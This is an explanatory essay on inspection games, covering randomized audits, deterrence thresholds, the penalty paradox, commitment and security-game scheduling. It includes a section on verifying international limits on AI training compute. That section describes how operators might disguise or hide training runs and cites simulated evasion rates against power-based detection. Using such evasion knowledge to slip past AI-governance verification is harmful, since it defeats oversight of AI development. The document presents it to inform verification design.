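# Inspection games: how to randomize inspections against an evader who plans around them

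## What an inspection game is and where the idea came from

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which one party, the inspector, checks whether another, the inspectee, complies with a rule. The inspectee has agreed to the rule or is subject to it, and stands to gain by breaking it unnoticed. The inspector lacks the staff, money or permission to check everything, and the inspectee knows this and plans accordingly. Tax audits, customs patrols, pollution controls, ticket checks on trains and the verification of arms treaties can all be modeled this way. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) take the inspector's purpose from the nuclear safeguards rules of 1972, which is to deter violations "by the risk of early detection". The best result for the inspector is therefore that nobody violates the rule, and catching a violator is second best.

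### Why a fixed plan fails

Take a train with two carriages and one ticket inspector, who has time to check one carriage per trip. If she always checks the front one, people without tickets sit at the back, and she catches nobody although she checks half the train. Alternating between the carriages is no better once regular passengers have noticed the pattern. If she tosses a coin before each trip, a passenger without a ticket runs a one-in-two risk wherever he sits, and her workload has not changed. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy: a choice by lottery, with probabilities that the player sets deliberately. She can even post the odds on the platform, as long as nobody learns how the coin fell. (Whether she gains by announcing the odds and binding herself to them, an arrangement called inspector leadership, is a separate matter.)

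The coin settles where to check but leaves open how often. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works this out for public transport in Munich, with three quantities: the fare f, the fine b, and the cost e of checking one passenger. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is 3 euros, the fine 60 and the cost of a check 1.50. The four possible outcomes, in euros, are then:

| | Passenger pays the fare | Passenger dodges |
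|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | railway 1.50, passenger −3 | railway 58.50, passenger −60 |
| Inspector does not check | railway 3, passenger −3 | railway 0, passenger 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the railway checks everybody, everybody pays, and the checks waste money. If it then stops checking, passengers stop paying, and checks become profitable again. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own, and this game has one only in mixed strategies.

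We find it by choosing each side's odds so that the other side is indifferent. An honest passenger pays 3 euros and a dodger pays 60 with probability p, so their expected payments are equal when p is 3/60, or 5% (in general f/b). The railway spends 1.50 on a check and collects 60 from each dodger it checks, so checking breaks even when 1.50/60, or 2.5%, of passengers dodge (in general e/b). Measuring gains and losses against compliance gives the same 5%, since an undetected dodger gains g = 3 euros, a caught one loses L = 57, and g/(g+L) is 3/60. This 5% is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which violating is no longer profitable.

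The Munich figures match the equilibrium in inspection frequency but not in revenue. In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported the city treasurer's complaint that fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. In equilibrium the two sums should be equal. The city was checking about as often as f/b required, so the frequency apparently didn't cause the shortfall. Avenhaus suspects that habitual dodgers recognized the inspectors before they could do their job, and that the inspectors took too little account of how passengers differ in when and how often they travel. Inspections have to be unpredictable to the inspectee, and the right frequency is much less effective if regular passengers can spot the inspectors in advance.

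### Payoffs and errors

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The ticket game is not zero-sum, because the money the railway spends on a check goes to no passenger. Arms control is even further from zero-sum. In Avenhaus's treaty model, both sides get zero if the inspected state complies. If a violation is detected, the state is penalized, but the inspector also loses because the treaty has failed to prevent the violation. If a violation goes undetected, the inspector loses more and the state gains. Both sides therefore prefer compliance to a detected violation.

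Zero-sum models are still useful. Avenhaus and Krieger often assume that a violation will occur and model only how long it goes undetected, which the inspector wants to shorten and the violator wants to prolong. The best inspection dates then depend only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to guess how much a state would value a bomb. That guess becomes necessary when the question is whether inspections deter violations.

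Officials have long disliked the premise that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that the concept of equilibrium requires this premise, because showing that compliance is stable means working out what the state would get by cheating. That seems to answer the objection without accusing any state.

So far the ticket inspector has read every ticket correctly, but in practice her card reader may reject a valid ticket (a false alarm) or accept a forged one (a miss). The probabilities of these errors are usually written α and β, respectively. In attribute sampling, where the inspector draws items at random and judges each one sound or defective, Avenhaus and Krieger allow only for misses. Where she measures a quantity, measurement error can also cause false alarms against an honest inspectee. Making false alarms less likely makes misses more likely. A reader so lenient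 that it never rejects a valid ticket will accept almost any forgery, and in general β approaches one as α approaches zero. A false alarm also harms both sides, which is one more reason these games are rarely zero-sum.

### Two neighbouring problems

If faults are randomly spread through each batch of bulbs, a factory that tests the first twenty does about as well as one that tests twenty chosen at random. But a dishonest supplier who knows that only the first twenty are tested will put the faulty bulbs at the back. Avenhaus and Krieger use this difference to separate inspection games from quality control, which has no strategic adversary. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) make the same point in *Inspection games*: a hypothesis test becomes a game once the inspectee can manipulate the data.

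Search problems have an adversary, but one who breaks no rule. In Avenhaus and Krieger's example, a submarine tries to escape a destroyer in war. The submarine is entitled to hide, and the destroyer has no interest in persuading it to behave lawfully. In an inspection game, the inspectee can always choose to comply, and the inspector aims to make compliance the better choice.

The same mathematics sometimes applies across these borders. A cautious engineer may assume that a machine will fail at the worst possible moment, as if it were trying to. Diamond's 1982 model, one of those in Avenhaus and Krieger's book, began as a reliability problem of this kind.

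### Three inspections or seven

The first inspection games came out of the Cold War. In 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a joint moratorium on nuclear tests while they negotiated a permanent ban. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to send teams to the site of suspicious tremors. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of the American documents, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would be spying.

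The United States moved further than the Soviet Union on the number of inspections. According to Time's *World test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, compared with the 20 the United States suggested, and withdrew the offer in November 1961. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. Khrushchev believed that an American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had offered between two and four, but Dean denied it and pointed out that no interpreter had been present. In February 1963 the United States lowered its demand to seven, and the Soviet Union again spoke of two or three.

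Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, tried to close the gap by asking what the inspections would deter. He observed in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)* that 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas with little of military interest. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner judged that this would deter about as well as a general quota of five. He recommended pooling the quotas over five years, which would give 15 inspections for the whole country, with at most four in any one year, and 10 for the Kuriles, with at most three. This would allow an average of five inspections a year and up to seven in a bad year.

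Wiesner asserted these equivalences without a calculation, but his reasoning is recognizably that of an inspection game. Kennedy had told Khrushchev that an unexplained tremor in a region without earthquakes would be highly suspicious in itself. A state that wanted to hide a test would therefore prefer a region with earthquakes, so extra inspections are most valuable there. Pooling also eases a weakness of strict annual quotas, under which an inspectee who has counted the third visit knows that no more will come that year.

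The comprehensive ban still failed. On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks. The treaty that the three countries signed on August 5 banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground testing legal. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI governance, Daley (2026) argues that the figures of three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. That is fair, though Wiesner had found that the way a quota works could be varied a good deal without changing its size.

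Dresher (1962), *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, contains what Avenhaus and Krieger consider probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. The inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use on a longer series of items or events, which may be goods from an assembly line or tremors under a test ban, and somebody may have tampered with the population he samples from. In the basic version, which von Stengel (2016) describes in *Recursive Inspection Games*, the inspectee can count the inspector's visits and violates at most once, and the inspector catches him only by inspecting in the period of the violation. Each early inspection leaves one fewer for later, and Dresher solved the game by reducing it, period by period, to shorter games of the same kind.

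Dresher's game was zero-sum. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, dropped that assumption and let the inspector announce a mixed strategy in advance. The inspectee had promised to comply, so he could not reasonably threaten to break that promise. *The inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (1967) examined the inspector's dependence on a system of detectors.

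The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned further studies in the same decade. Test-ban problems dominated the field until about 1968, according to a 1996 survey, *Inspection games in arms control*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then shifted attention to nuclear material accounting and its measurement errors. From 1985, treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons brought new problems.

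### The AI case

Proposals for verifying limits on AI training describe the same game but call the inspector the "verifier" and the inspectee the "prover". Daley's reference case is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that requires each side to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. The violation is an undeclared run above that threshold. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records of what their chips do. A joint secretariat compares these records with chip inventories and requests access when it finds a discrepancy.

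Inside a data center the inspector faces a second sampling problem, because she cannot examine every chip or every record. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips log snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The inspector examines some of the chips, and for each snapshot on them the operator must supply a transcript of the training that produced it. A small cluster that both sides trust then reruns segments of the training, so that the inspector can confirm the transcript without seeing the operator's data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related scheme in which operators keep registries of chip activity and a trusted data center reruns part of it. Such a check has to establish what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls faithfulness and uniqueness. Faithfulness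 means that the declared workload yields the claimed results, and uniqueness means that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration without running that workload.

Like the ticket reader, these tests can err in both directions. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm of training in a facility's electricity use. With a false alarm probability of 1%, their method caught at least 96% of the training runs that an operator did not try to hide. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, the most successful concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, their method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm probability of 0.1% per run. Both the power data and the evader were simulated, so a determined operator may hide training better.

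An operator who wants to carry out a forbidden computing run can disguise it as permitted work at a declared site, spread it over several firms or countries, or use a site the inspector doesn't know about. Random checks at declared sites mainly help detect disguised runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that the smallest undeclared sites inspectors can find have roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of computing capacity) if nobody conceals them. If operators actively conceal their sites, inspectors cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

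The inspection budget is tight because visits take a lot of labour and expose secrets. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring, although it rates periodic and surprise inspections as feasible today. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs at once, so a government may limit access for reasons unrelated to cheating. Late detection is worse here than on a train, because an inspector who finds the run after the operator has finished it and copied the model can no longer stop it.

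### What each kind of evidence can show

Given stated gains, penalties and error rates, an analyst can use theory to derive the best inspection plan and show how it changes when those quantities do. Theory cannot supply the quantities or show that real inspectees calculate in this way. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that serious applications are still rare, and they found none in the open literature for the much-studied problem of smugglers crossing a strait. Laboratory experiments can directly test whether people behave as the theory assumes, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can see every violation, including those the inspector misses. But the experiments are artificial, since volunteers stand in for firms or governments and play for small sums.

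Field studies let researchers observe how firms or taxpayers with real stakes respond when an agency changes how often or how predictably it inspects. But researchers usually see only detected violations, so a fall in recorded violations may mean better compliance or better hiding. The history of inspection regimes is the only one of these sources that shows what sovereign states will let inspectors do and how those states behave once inspectors arrive. However, it offers few cases, and a state that cheated without being caught appears in the record as compliant.

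## Theory: penalties, inspection rates and the value of commitment

The smallest inspection game has one inspector, one site and one period. The inspector decides whether to visit, the inspectee decides whether to violate, and neither knows what the other has chosen. A visit always exposes a violation and never produces a false alarm, so the detection probability D equals the inspection probability p. This game is enough to work out what the inspector gains from a heavier penalty, and from announcing how often she will inspect and keeping to it.

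### Deriving the two probabilities

Suppose the inspectee gets 0 if he complies, whether or not anyone visits. He gains g = 10 from an undetected violation and loses L = 30 if he is caught. Each visit costs the inspector 1. An undetected violation costs her 50, and a caught one costs her 10 on top of the visit, because she would rather he had complied. The units could be millions of euros.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
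|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | inspector −1, inspectee 0 | inspector −11, inspectee −30 |
| Inspector stays away | inspector 0, inspectee 0 | inspector −50, inspectee 10 |

As in the ticket game, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. If the inspector visits with probability p, a violation is worth 10(1 − p) − 30p = 10 − 40p to the inspectee, and complying is worth 0. The two are equal when p is 10/40, or 25%, and in general when p is g/(g+L). The inspectee prefers to violate below this deterrence threshold and to comply above it. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to g. It is 50% when the loss equals the gain, 25% when the loss is three times the gain, and 5% when the loss is 19 times the gain, as in the Munich example.

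The violation probability q follows from the inspector's payoffs in the same way. A visit gives her −1 − 10q on average, and staying away gives her −50q. These are equal when 40q = 1, so q is 2.5%. This is the cost of a visit (1) divided by what she saves by catching a violation (50 − 10 = 40). Her average payoff is −1.25 whether or not she visits, and the inspectee's is 0.

The inspection probability depends only on the inspectee's payoffs, and the violation probability depends only on the inspector's. The inspector's payoffs determine the violation probability because, in equilibrium, violations are just common enough to make her visits worth their cost. If violations were rarer than 2.5%, visits would cost her more than they saved, and she would stop. If they were more common, she would visit every time.

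Doubling the penalty to L = 60 lowers the inspection probability to 10/70, or about 14%, but the violation probability stays at 2.5% because L does not appear in the inspector's payoffs. Her average payoff also stays at −1.25, because she spends about 0.11 less on visits but loses the same amount through violations she no longer catches. The evader is no better off in this game either.

### Do heavier penalties reduce violations?

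That result contradicts the standard economic account of crime, which goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work. In Becker's account, an offender weighs his gain against the punishment he expects, so crime falls when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Because inspectors cost money and harsher penalties cost little, a government does best with heavy penalties and few inspections. In the example above, if inspections stayed at 25%, raising L to 60 would make violating worth 7.5 less than complying, and nobody would violate.

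The political scientist George Tsebelis objected to assuming a fixed inspection rate, such as 25%. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) compares a person deciding whether to go out in the rain with a driver deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain doesn't depend on who goes out, so the walker can treat it as fixed. The chance of meeting the police does depend on how many people speed, because the police prefer to do something else when everyone obeys the law. Tsebelis called the mistake of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone until he found a footprint.

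Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used this game to argue against both the economists who would raise penalties and the sociologists who would improve social conditions. In his account, a heavier penalty reduces violations at first. The police then notice that patrols find little and cut them back, and drivers respond by speeding more. Violations return to their old rate, with less enforcement. He found the same for measures that reward good behaviour, which sociologists of crime tend to favour. If complying earned our inspectee 5 instead of 0, the inspection probability would fall by half, to 12.5%, and violations would remain at 2.5%.

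Tsebelis therefore argued that anyone who wants fewer violations should change the inspector's payoffs. Halving the cost of a visit to 0.5 would halve violations to 1.25%, while the inspection probability would stay at 25%. He applied the same reasoning to regulated firms, subordinates in a hierarchy and economic sanctions between states, except where the target loses less from a sanction than it gains from the offence. In that case the target offends every time, and neither side randomizes.

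The evidence he offered was thin. He relied on Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which judged the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. A failure to find an effect in poor data is a long way from showing that there is none. A more telling test would look at the inspectors, since Tsebelis's model predicts that they will cut back when penalties rise and Becker's does not. (Laboratory studies such as Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, can observe both sides.)

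Several critics accept Tsebelis's algebra but dispute his payoffs. He let the offender's penalty vary while the inspector's reward for catching an offender stayed fixed. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, argue that the two are necessarily linked, and show this with a model of tax evasion by Luis Corchón. The taxpayer owes a tax T. If an audit catches him evading, he pays T plus a fine of d times T, and the money goes to the tax agency, which spends c on each audit. In equilibrium the agency audits with probability 1/(1+d), and the taxpayer evades with probability c/(T(1+d)). With a tax of 100, an audit cost of 10 and a fine equal to the tax, the agency audits half of all returns and 5% of taxpayers evade. If the fine is three times the tax, both figures halve, to 25% and 2.5%.

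The ticket game has the same feature, since the railway keeps the fines. Doubling the Munich fine to 120 euros would halve both the checks and the dodging. But under a treaty, a heavier penalty can also hurt the inspector, since economic sanctions usually hurt the state that imposes them. If doubling L to 60 also raised the inspector's own loss from a caught violation from 10 to 20, she would save only 30 by catching one, and the equilibrium violation probability would rise from 2.5% to 3.3%. The effect of a heavier penalty on violations therefore depends on whether the inspector gains or loses from it, and the paradox holds in its pure form only when the penalty leaves her payoffs unchanged.

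Chiarini and Marzano also doubt that tax evaders randomize. At the equilibrium odds, every choice gives a player the same payoff, so he has no positive reason to choose the right mixture. They prefer an interpretation from the game theorist John Harsanyi, in which each side knows something private about its own payoffs. A taxpayer may know how good his chances on appeal are, and the agency knows how busy its auditors are. Each then has a definite best choice, which looks random only to the other side. This makes the equilibrium more believable, but it does not show that harsher penalties by themselves reduce evasion, because the frequencies approach those of the mixed equilibrium as the private differences shrink. Tsebelis had used the same fact to support his own result.

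Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argue that even when both sides choose at the same time, the paradox holds only if the players have a few separate options and the changes in payoffs are small. For example, if a large change made complying worth more than 10 to our inspectee, he would have no reason to violate even unobserved, and violations would drop to zero. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more models, one in which each side is unsure of the other's payoffs and one in which each has more than two options, and reached his original conclusion in both.

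Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection, that the paradox fails when the policy-maker moves first, seems to me the decisive one for inspections. Becker assumes a fixed probability of inspection, while Tsebelis assumes that the inspector inspects less as soon as compliance improves. Which assumption fits a given regime depends on whether its inspector can hold her rate steady. An agency that cannot change its staffing for five years is closer to Becker's case, at least for that period.

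### Inspector leadership

Suppose the inspector announces her inspection probability and binds herself to it before the inspectee decides. He knows the probability but not the outcome of each draw, and picks whatever suits him best. The table shows the result for several announcements, with the payoffs used above.

| Announced probability | What violating is worth to the inspectee | His response | Inspector's average payoff |
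|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | violates | −50 |
| 24% | 0.4 | violates | −40.64 |
| 25% | 0 | complies | −0.25 |
| 26% | −0.4 | complies | −0.26 |
| 100% | −30 | complies | −1 |

The inspector does best to announce an inspection probability of 25%, the same as in the game without commitment. The inspectee now complies, and the inspector's payoff rises from −1.25 to −0.25, with the remaining loss due entirely to her inspections. The inspectee averages 0 in both games, so with these payoffs he has no reason when negotiating a treaty to prefer an inspector who keeps her inspection probability secret.

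The 25% row assumes that the inspectee complies, although at exactly 25% the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what was better for the inspector. He added that an inspector who distrusted this assumption could announce a slightly higher rate and lose almost nothing. At 26%, the inspectee strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector's payoff is 0.01 lower.

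A 1991 paper on inspector leadership by Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir turned Maschler's remark into a proof, according to von Stengel, who gives the general version for games with two choices on each side. Imagine that the inspectee responded to 25% by violating one time in a hundred. The inspector would then average −0.65, and she could do better by announcing 25.1%, better still with 25.01%, and so on. However close to 25% she went, she could always go a little closer, so she would have no best announcement and the game would have no equilibrium of this kind. One exists only if the indifferent inspectee complies. This is a mathematical convenience more than a claim about human nature, and a real inspector should take the extra point. (Von Stengel extends the result to repeated inspections, in which the inspectee complies for as long as the inspector has visits left.)

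If the police move first and cannot revise their inspection rate, von Stengel's proof applies and violations drop to zero. Tsebelis had claimed that his paradox survives even when the police move first. He reasoned that a rate above the equilibrium one would stop all violations, so the police would want to lower it, and that a rate below it would cause constant violations, so they would want to raise it. But this argument lets the police change their rate after seeing how the public responds, which means they have not committed to it.

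Commitment also makes heavier penalties useful. With L at 60, a committed inspector needs to visit only 14% of the time, and her payoff improves from −0.25 to −0.14. If the inspector can commit, Becker's recipe of severe penalties and few inspections is sound within the model. But the model leaves out honest mistakes and corrupt officials, and Chiarini and Marzano point out that both become more serious as the penalty grows.

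The value of committing to an inspection rate depends on how much the inspector minds the violation itself. The Munich railway would earn nothing extra by committing. If it checks 5% of passengers, it collects 2.925 euros per trip after costs whether everyone pays or everyone dodges, because the fines make up for the lost fares. It earns the same amount without commitment. Commitment is worth more to a treaty inspector, because no fine can make up for a violation that produces a bomb.

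An inspector who profits from catching people may even use her announcement to encourage violations. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding policemen increases crime*, found that when the inspector leads, stronger incentives to enforce the law can increase the number of infractions. With the numbers used here, this can happen, for example, if the inspector gets a bonus of 20 for each violation she catches and somebody else bears the harm of those she misses. If she announces 26%, everyone complies and she pays 0.26 for visits that earn her nothing. If she announces 24%, everyone violates and she makes about 2.2 on average, since each catch brings her 20 and costs her 11. Tsebelis's advice to work on the inspector's incentives can therefore increase violations unless she also bears the harm of those she misses.

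### What commitment requires

The inspectee responds to the inspection rate he believes in. If the inspector visits 25% of the time but he thinks the rate is 10%, he expects a violation to be worth 6, and he violates. He learns the true rate only slowly from experience. The chance of ten periods without a visit is about 6% if the rate is 25% and about 35% if it is 10%, so a run of that length should make him suspect that the rate is the lower one, but it doesn't settle the matter. An inspectee with only a short record has to trust either the inspector or the procedure she uses to draw her visits.

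Von Stengel describes the inspector's lottery as a roulette wheel whose odds the inspectee can verify. The draw must leave the inspectee no time to react. For example, a public draw at the end of each month could decide whether inspectors examine that month's records, provided the inspectee cannot alter them afterwards. As an extension, von Stengel suggests studying a treaty that fixes an overall inspection frequency and a public device for the draws. Such a device would also protect the inspector, who could show that a visit resulted from the lottery and not from a political grudge.

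Keeping the promise is harder than making it credible on the first day. Without commitment, the inspector had a reason to visit because a 2.5% chance of violation, multiplied by 40, exactly equals the visit's cost of 1. Under leadership the inspectee never violates, so visits find nothing, and on any given day she would do better to stay at home while he goes on believing in the 25% inspection rate. If he finds out, or guesses that she thinks this way, the two are back in the game that costs her 1.25 per period.

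An inspectorate that has found no violations for ten years may be deterring them all or wasting its money. Its inspection record looks the same in both cases, which makes it hard to defend its budget with results. Someone other than the inspector therefore has to keep the inspection rate up. A law or treaty can oblige her to carry out the visits that the lottery selects, and a legislature can fund them several years ahead. Paying her per violation found would be the wrong remedy, because she would earn nothing for inspections that deter every violation.

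The third problem is that an inspectee discounts the penalty L if he doubts that anyone will impose it. If punishment follows detection with probability s, and an unpunished violator keeps his gain of 10, then the inspection probability p multiplied by s must reach 25% to deter him. If punishment follows detection half the time, the inspector has to visit half the time. If it follows less than a quarter of the time, even constant inspection will not deter him.

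Detection deters better when it stops the violation than when it only records it. If a caught but unpunished violator has to give up his gain and ends with a payoff of 0, the required inspection probability is 10/(10 + 30s). This is 40% when punishment follows half the time and 57% when it follows a quarter of the time. It approaches 100% only as punishment becomes very unlikely. An inspector who doubts that her government will impose sanctions therefore has good reason to look for violations she can still interrupt.

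An inspector may be reluctant to punish a proven violation because the violation has already happened, and if sanctions reduce her side's payoff by 15, imposing them means losing 15 more. In a game played once, an inspectee who foresees this will treat L as zero. The threat to punish is like the promise to keep inspecting, in that it is useful beforehand but carrying it out hurts the inspector. Keeping the inspection promise means a small loss in every period, while the threat leads to a large loss, but only if it fails to deter. Von Stengel uses this in his version of the leadership game, where the size of the inspector's loss from a caught violation doesn't matter because no violation occurs.

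Punishment that also hurts the punisher can make an inspector less willing to inspect. Suppose a rule forced the inspector's side to sanction every violator it caught, and it lost more than 39 each time by doing so. It would then lose more from a caught violation than the 50 it loses from an undetected one, and an inspector without a binding schedule would prefer not to find violations. Penalties that somebody else imposes, or that take effect automatically, such as the loss of a deposit held by a third party, avoid both problems. Chiarini and Marzano conclude from the history of Italian tax enforcement that tougher sentences deter only if punishment is certain and the government can carry it out. Punishment is similarly uncertain under any agreement on AI training that doesn't specify how its parties would respond to a breach.

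### When the inspector does not know g and L

The deterrence threshold depends only on g and L, and the inspector has to guess both. Akira Okada calls such quantities political parameters in his foreword to the book by Avenhaus and Krieger.

Suppose the inspector probably faces the inspectee described so far, whose threshold is 25%, but may face a more tempted one, whose gain is 30. With a loss of 30 if caught, the tempted inspectee has a threshold of 50%. The inspector cannot tell which one she faces. If she announces a rate of 50%, either one complies and she pays 0.5 for visits. If she announces 25%, she pays only 0.25 for visits, but the tempted inspectee violates, and she loses 40 on average if she faces him. The lower rate is better only if the chance of facing him is below 0.25/40, or about 0.6%.

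Inspecting too rarely is therefore a much worse error than inspecting too often. This inspector loses 0.1 per period if her rate is ten percentage points too high, but she can lose 40 if it is one point too low. She should set her rate for the most tempted inspectee she considers plausible, rather than for the average one. The argument weakens as visits become more expensive. If a visit cost 20 instead of 1, she should raise the rate to 50% only if the chance of facing the tempted inspectee exceeded 12.5%.

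Sometimes the inspector's budget or access rights limit her to a 25% inspection rate. Commitment then no longer eliminates violations, because the less tempted inspectee complies but the more tempted one violates. In this case a heavier penalty reduces violations, as Becker supposed. Raising L from 30 to 60 lowers the more tempted inspectee's threshold from 50% to 33%, which is still above her limit. At L = 90 the threshold falls to 25%, and any larger penalty deters him, provided he believes it will be imposed.

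## Theory: how to spread inspections over sites and items

An inspectee with several sites can choose where to violate as well as whether to. An inspection rate that would deter him at one site does little good if he can violate more safely at another, so the inspector has to set the inspection probabilities for all sites together. As in the one-site game with inspector leadership, she announces the probabilities and keeps to them, and a visit to a site always exposes any violation there.

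### Making the sites equally tempting

Suppose the inspectee runs three sites and will violate at no more than one. An undetected violation gains him 10 at site A, 6 at site B and 2 at site C, and he loses 30 if the inspector catches him at any site. If she visits a site with probability p, a violation there is worth g − p(g+L) to him, where g is his gain if undetected and L is his loss if caught. That is 10 − 40p at A, 6 − 36p at B and 2 − 32p at C. These values reach zero when the visit probabilities are 25%, 16.7% and 6.3%, so deterring him at all three sites takes an average of about 0.25 + 0.167 + 0.063 = 0.48 visits per period.

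Now suppose she can make only 0.3 visits per period. The table shows what a violation at each site is worth to him under four ways of dividing the visits.

| Division of 0.3 visits (A, B, C) | Worth at A | Worth at B | Worth at C | His best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 6 | 2.4 | −1.2 | 6 |
| All on A: 0.3, 0, 0 | −2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| In proportion to the gains: 0.167, 0.1, 0.033 | 3.33 | 2.4 | 0.93 | 3.33 |
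| Equalized: 0.195, 0.105, 0 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 2 | 2.21 |

The last row is the best she can do. To make A less attractive, she would have to move visits there from B, and he would then violate at B. Visits to C would be wasted, because C offers him less than he can get elsewhere even if it is never inspected. The equalizing principle is that every site worth violating at should offer the evader the same expected gain, and the remaining sites should get no visits.

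A site needs an inspection probability of (g − v)/(g + L), where v is that common gain. The probabilities for A and B must add up to 0.3, so (10 − v)/40 + (6 − v)/36 = 0.3, which gives v = 2.21. If v had been below 2, C would also have needed visits, and the sum would have had a third term.

The inspectee still violates, since he gets 2.21 from violating and 0 from complying. Equalizing helps deter an inspectee who has another reason to comply worth more than 2.21 to him, such as a scruple or a domestic opponent who might expose him. A heavier penalty could deter him even without such a reason. If L were 60, the three thresholds would add up to 0.27, so 0.3 visits would be enough.

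### Security games

Computer scientists study the same problem in what they call security games, where a defender guards targets and an attacker watches the guards before choosing a target. In the basic version, the attacker always attacks something. We can turn this version into an inspection game by adding a dummy target that represents compliance and is worth zero to both sides.

The defender's optimization problem looks circular, because the best probabilities depend on which target the attacker picks and his pick depends on the probabilities. The standard way out is to try every target in turn. For each one, the defender assumes that he will attack it and looks for the probabilities that give her the highest payoff, subject to three conditions:

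- No other target is more attractive to him than the assumed one.
- Each probability lies between 0 and 1.
- The probabilities add up to no more than the number of guards.

Each of these problems is a linear program, which a computer solves quickly, and the defender adopts the best of the solutions. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, he attacks the one the defender would prefer, as in Maschler's model.

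In *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) made it practical to solve such problems with many targets. There are about 17 trillion ways to assign ten guards to 100 targets, and earlier methods needed a separate probability for each assignment. But the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there, so 100 probabilities, one per target, are enough to calculate the expected payoffs.

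Their fastest algorithm, ORIGAMI, adds targets to the inspection plan one at a time. On our three sites, it starts with no inspections, when the inspectee would choose A for a gain of 10. It raises A's probability to 10%, where A is worth 6 to the inspectee, the same as B. It then raises A and B together until both are worth 2, the same as C, which takes 20% at A and 11.1% at B, or 0.31 visits in total. Finally, it raises all three until they are worth nothing, at a total of 0.48 visits. With only 0.3 visits available, it runs out just before it would start inspecting C. The algorithm also stops if any target reaches 100%, because further visits cannot make that target less attractive.

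The returns diminish as the list grows. The first 0.1 visits reduce the inspectee's best gain by 4, the next 0.21 reduce it by another 4, and the last 0.17 by only 2. However, it takes those last visits to deter him.

ORIGAMI requires that covering a target always helps the defender and always hurts the attacker. This usually holds for inspections, but not for the inspector in the previous section who lost more from a violation she caught than from one she missed.

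### Turning site probabilities into a schedule

With one inspector, the lottery is easy. She draws a random number between 0 and 1, visits A if it is below 0.195, visits B if it is between 0.195 and 0.3, and otherwise stays at home. With several inspectors, the lottery takes more care. Suppose two inspectors have to cover four sites with probabilities of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%. If they drew a separate lot for each site, they would select all four sites about 4% of the time, which is more than two people can visit, and no sites about 4% of the time.

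They can instead draw one of three pairs of sites: the first and second with probability 40%, the first and third with probability 40%, or the second and fourth with probability 20%. The inspectors then visit each site with exactly its intended probability, and both work every day. Kiekintveld and colleagues show that such a lottery always exists if any inspector can visit any site, no site's probability exceeds 100%, and the probabilities add up to no more than the number of inspectors.

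Real inspectors are less interchangeable. A manager may be allowed to audit only her own staff, and an accountant isn't qualified to inspect a reactor. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) represents these limits as a grid with a row for each inspector and a column for each target. Each cell holds the probability that the inspector visits the target, which is zero if she isn't allowed or qualified to go. As long as no row or column adds up to more than one, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over daily assignments produces exactly these probabilities. The limits also restrict which inspection probabilities are possible for the targets. For example, if only one inspector is qualified to visit three of the targets, the probabilities for those three cannot add up to more than one.

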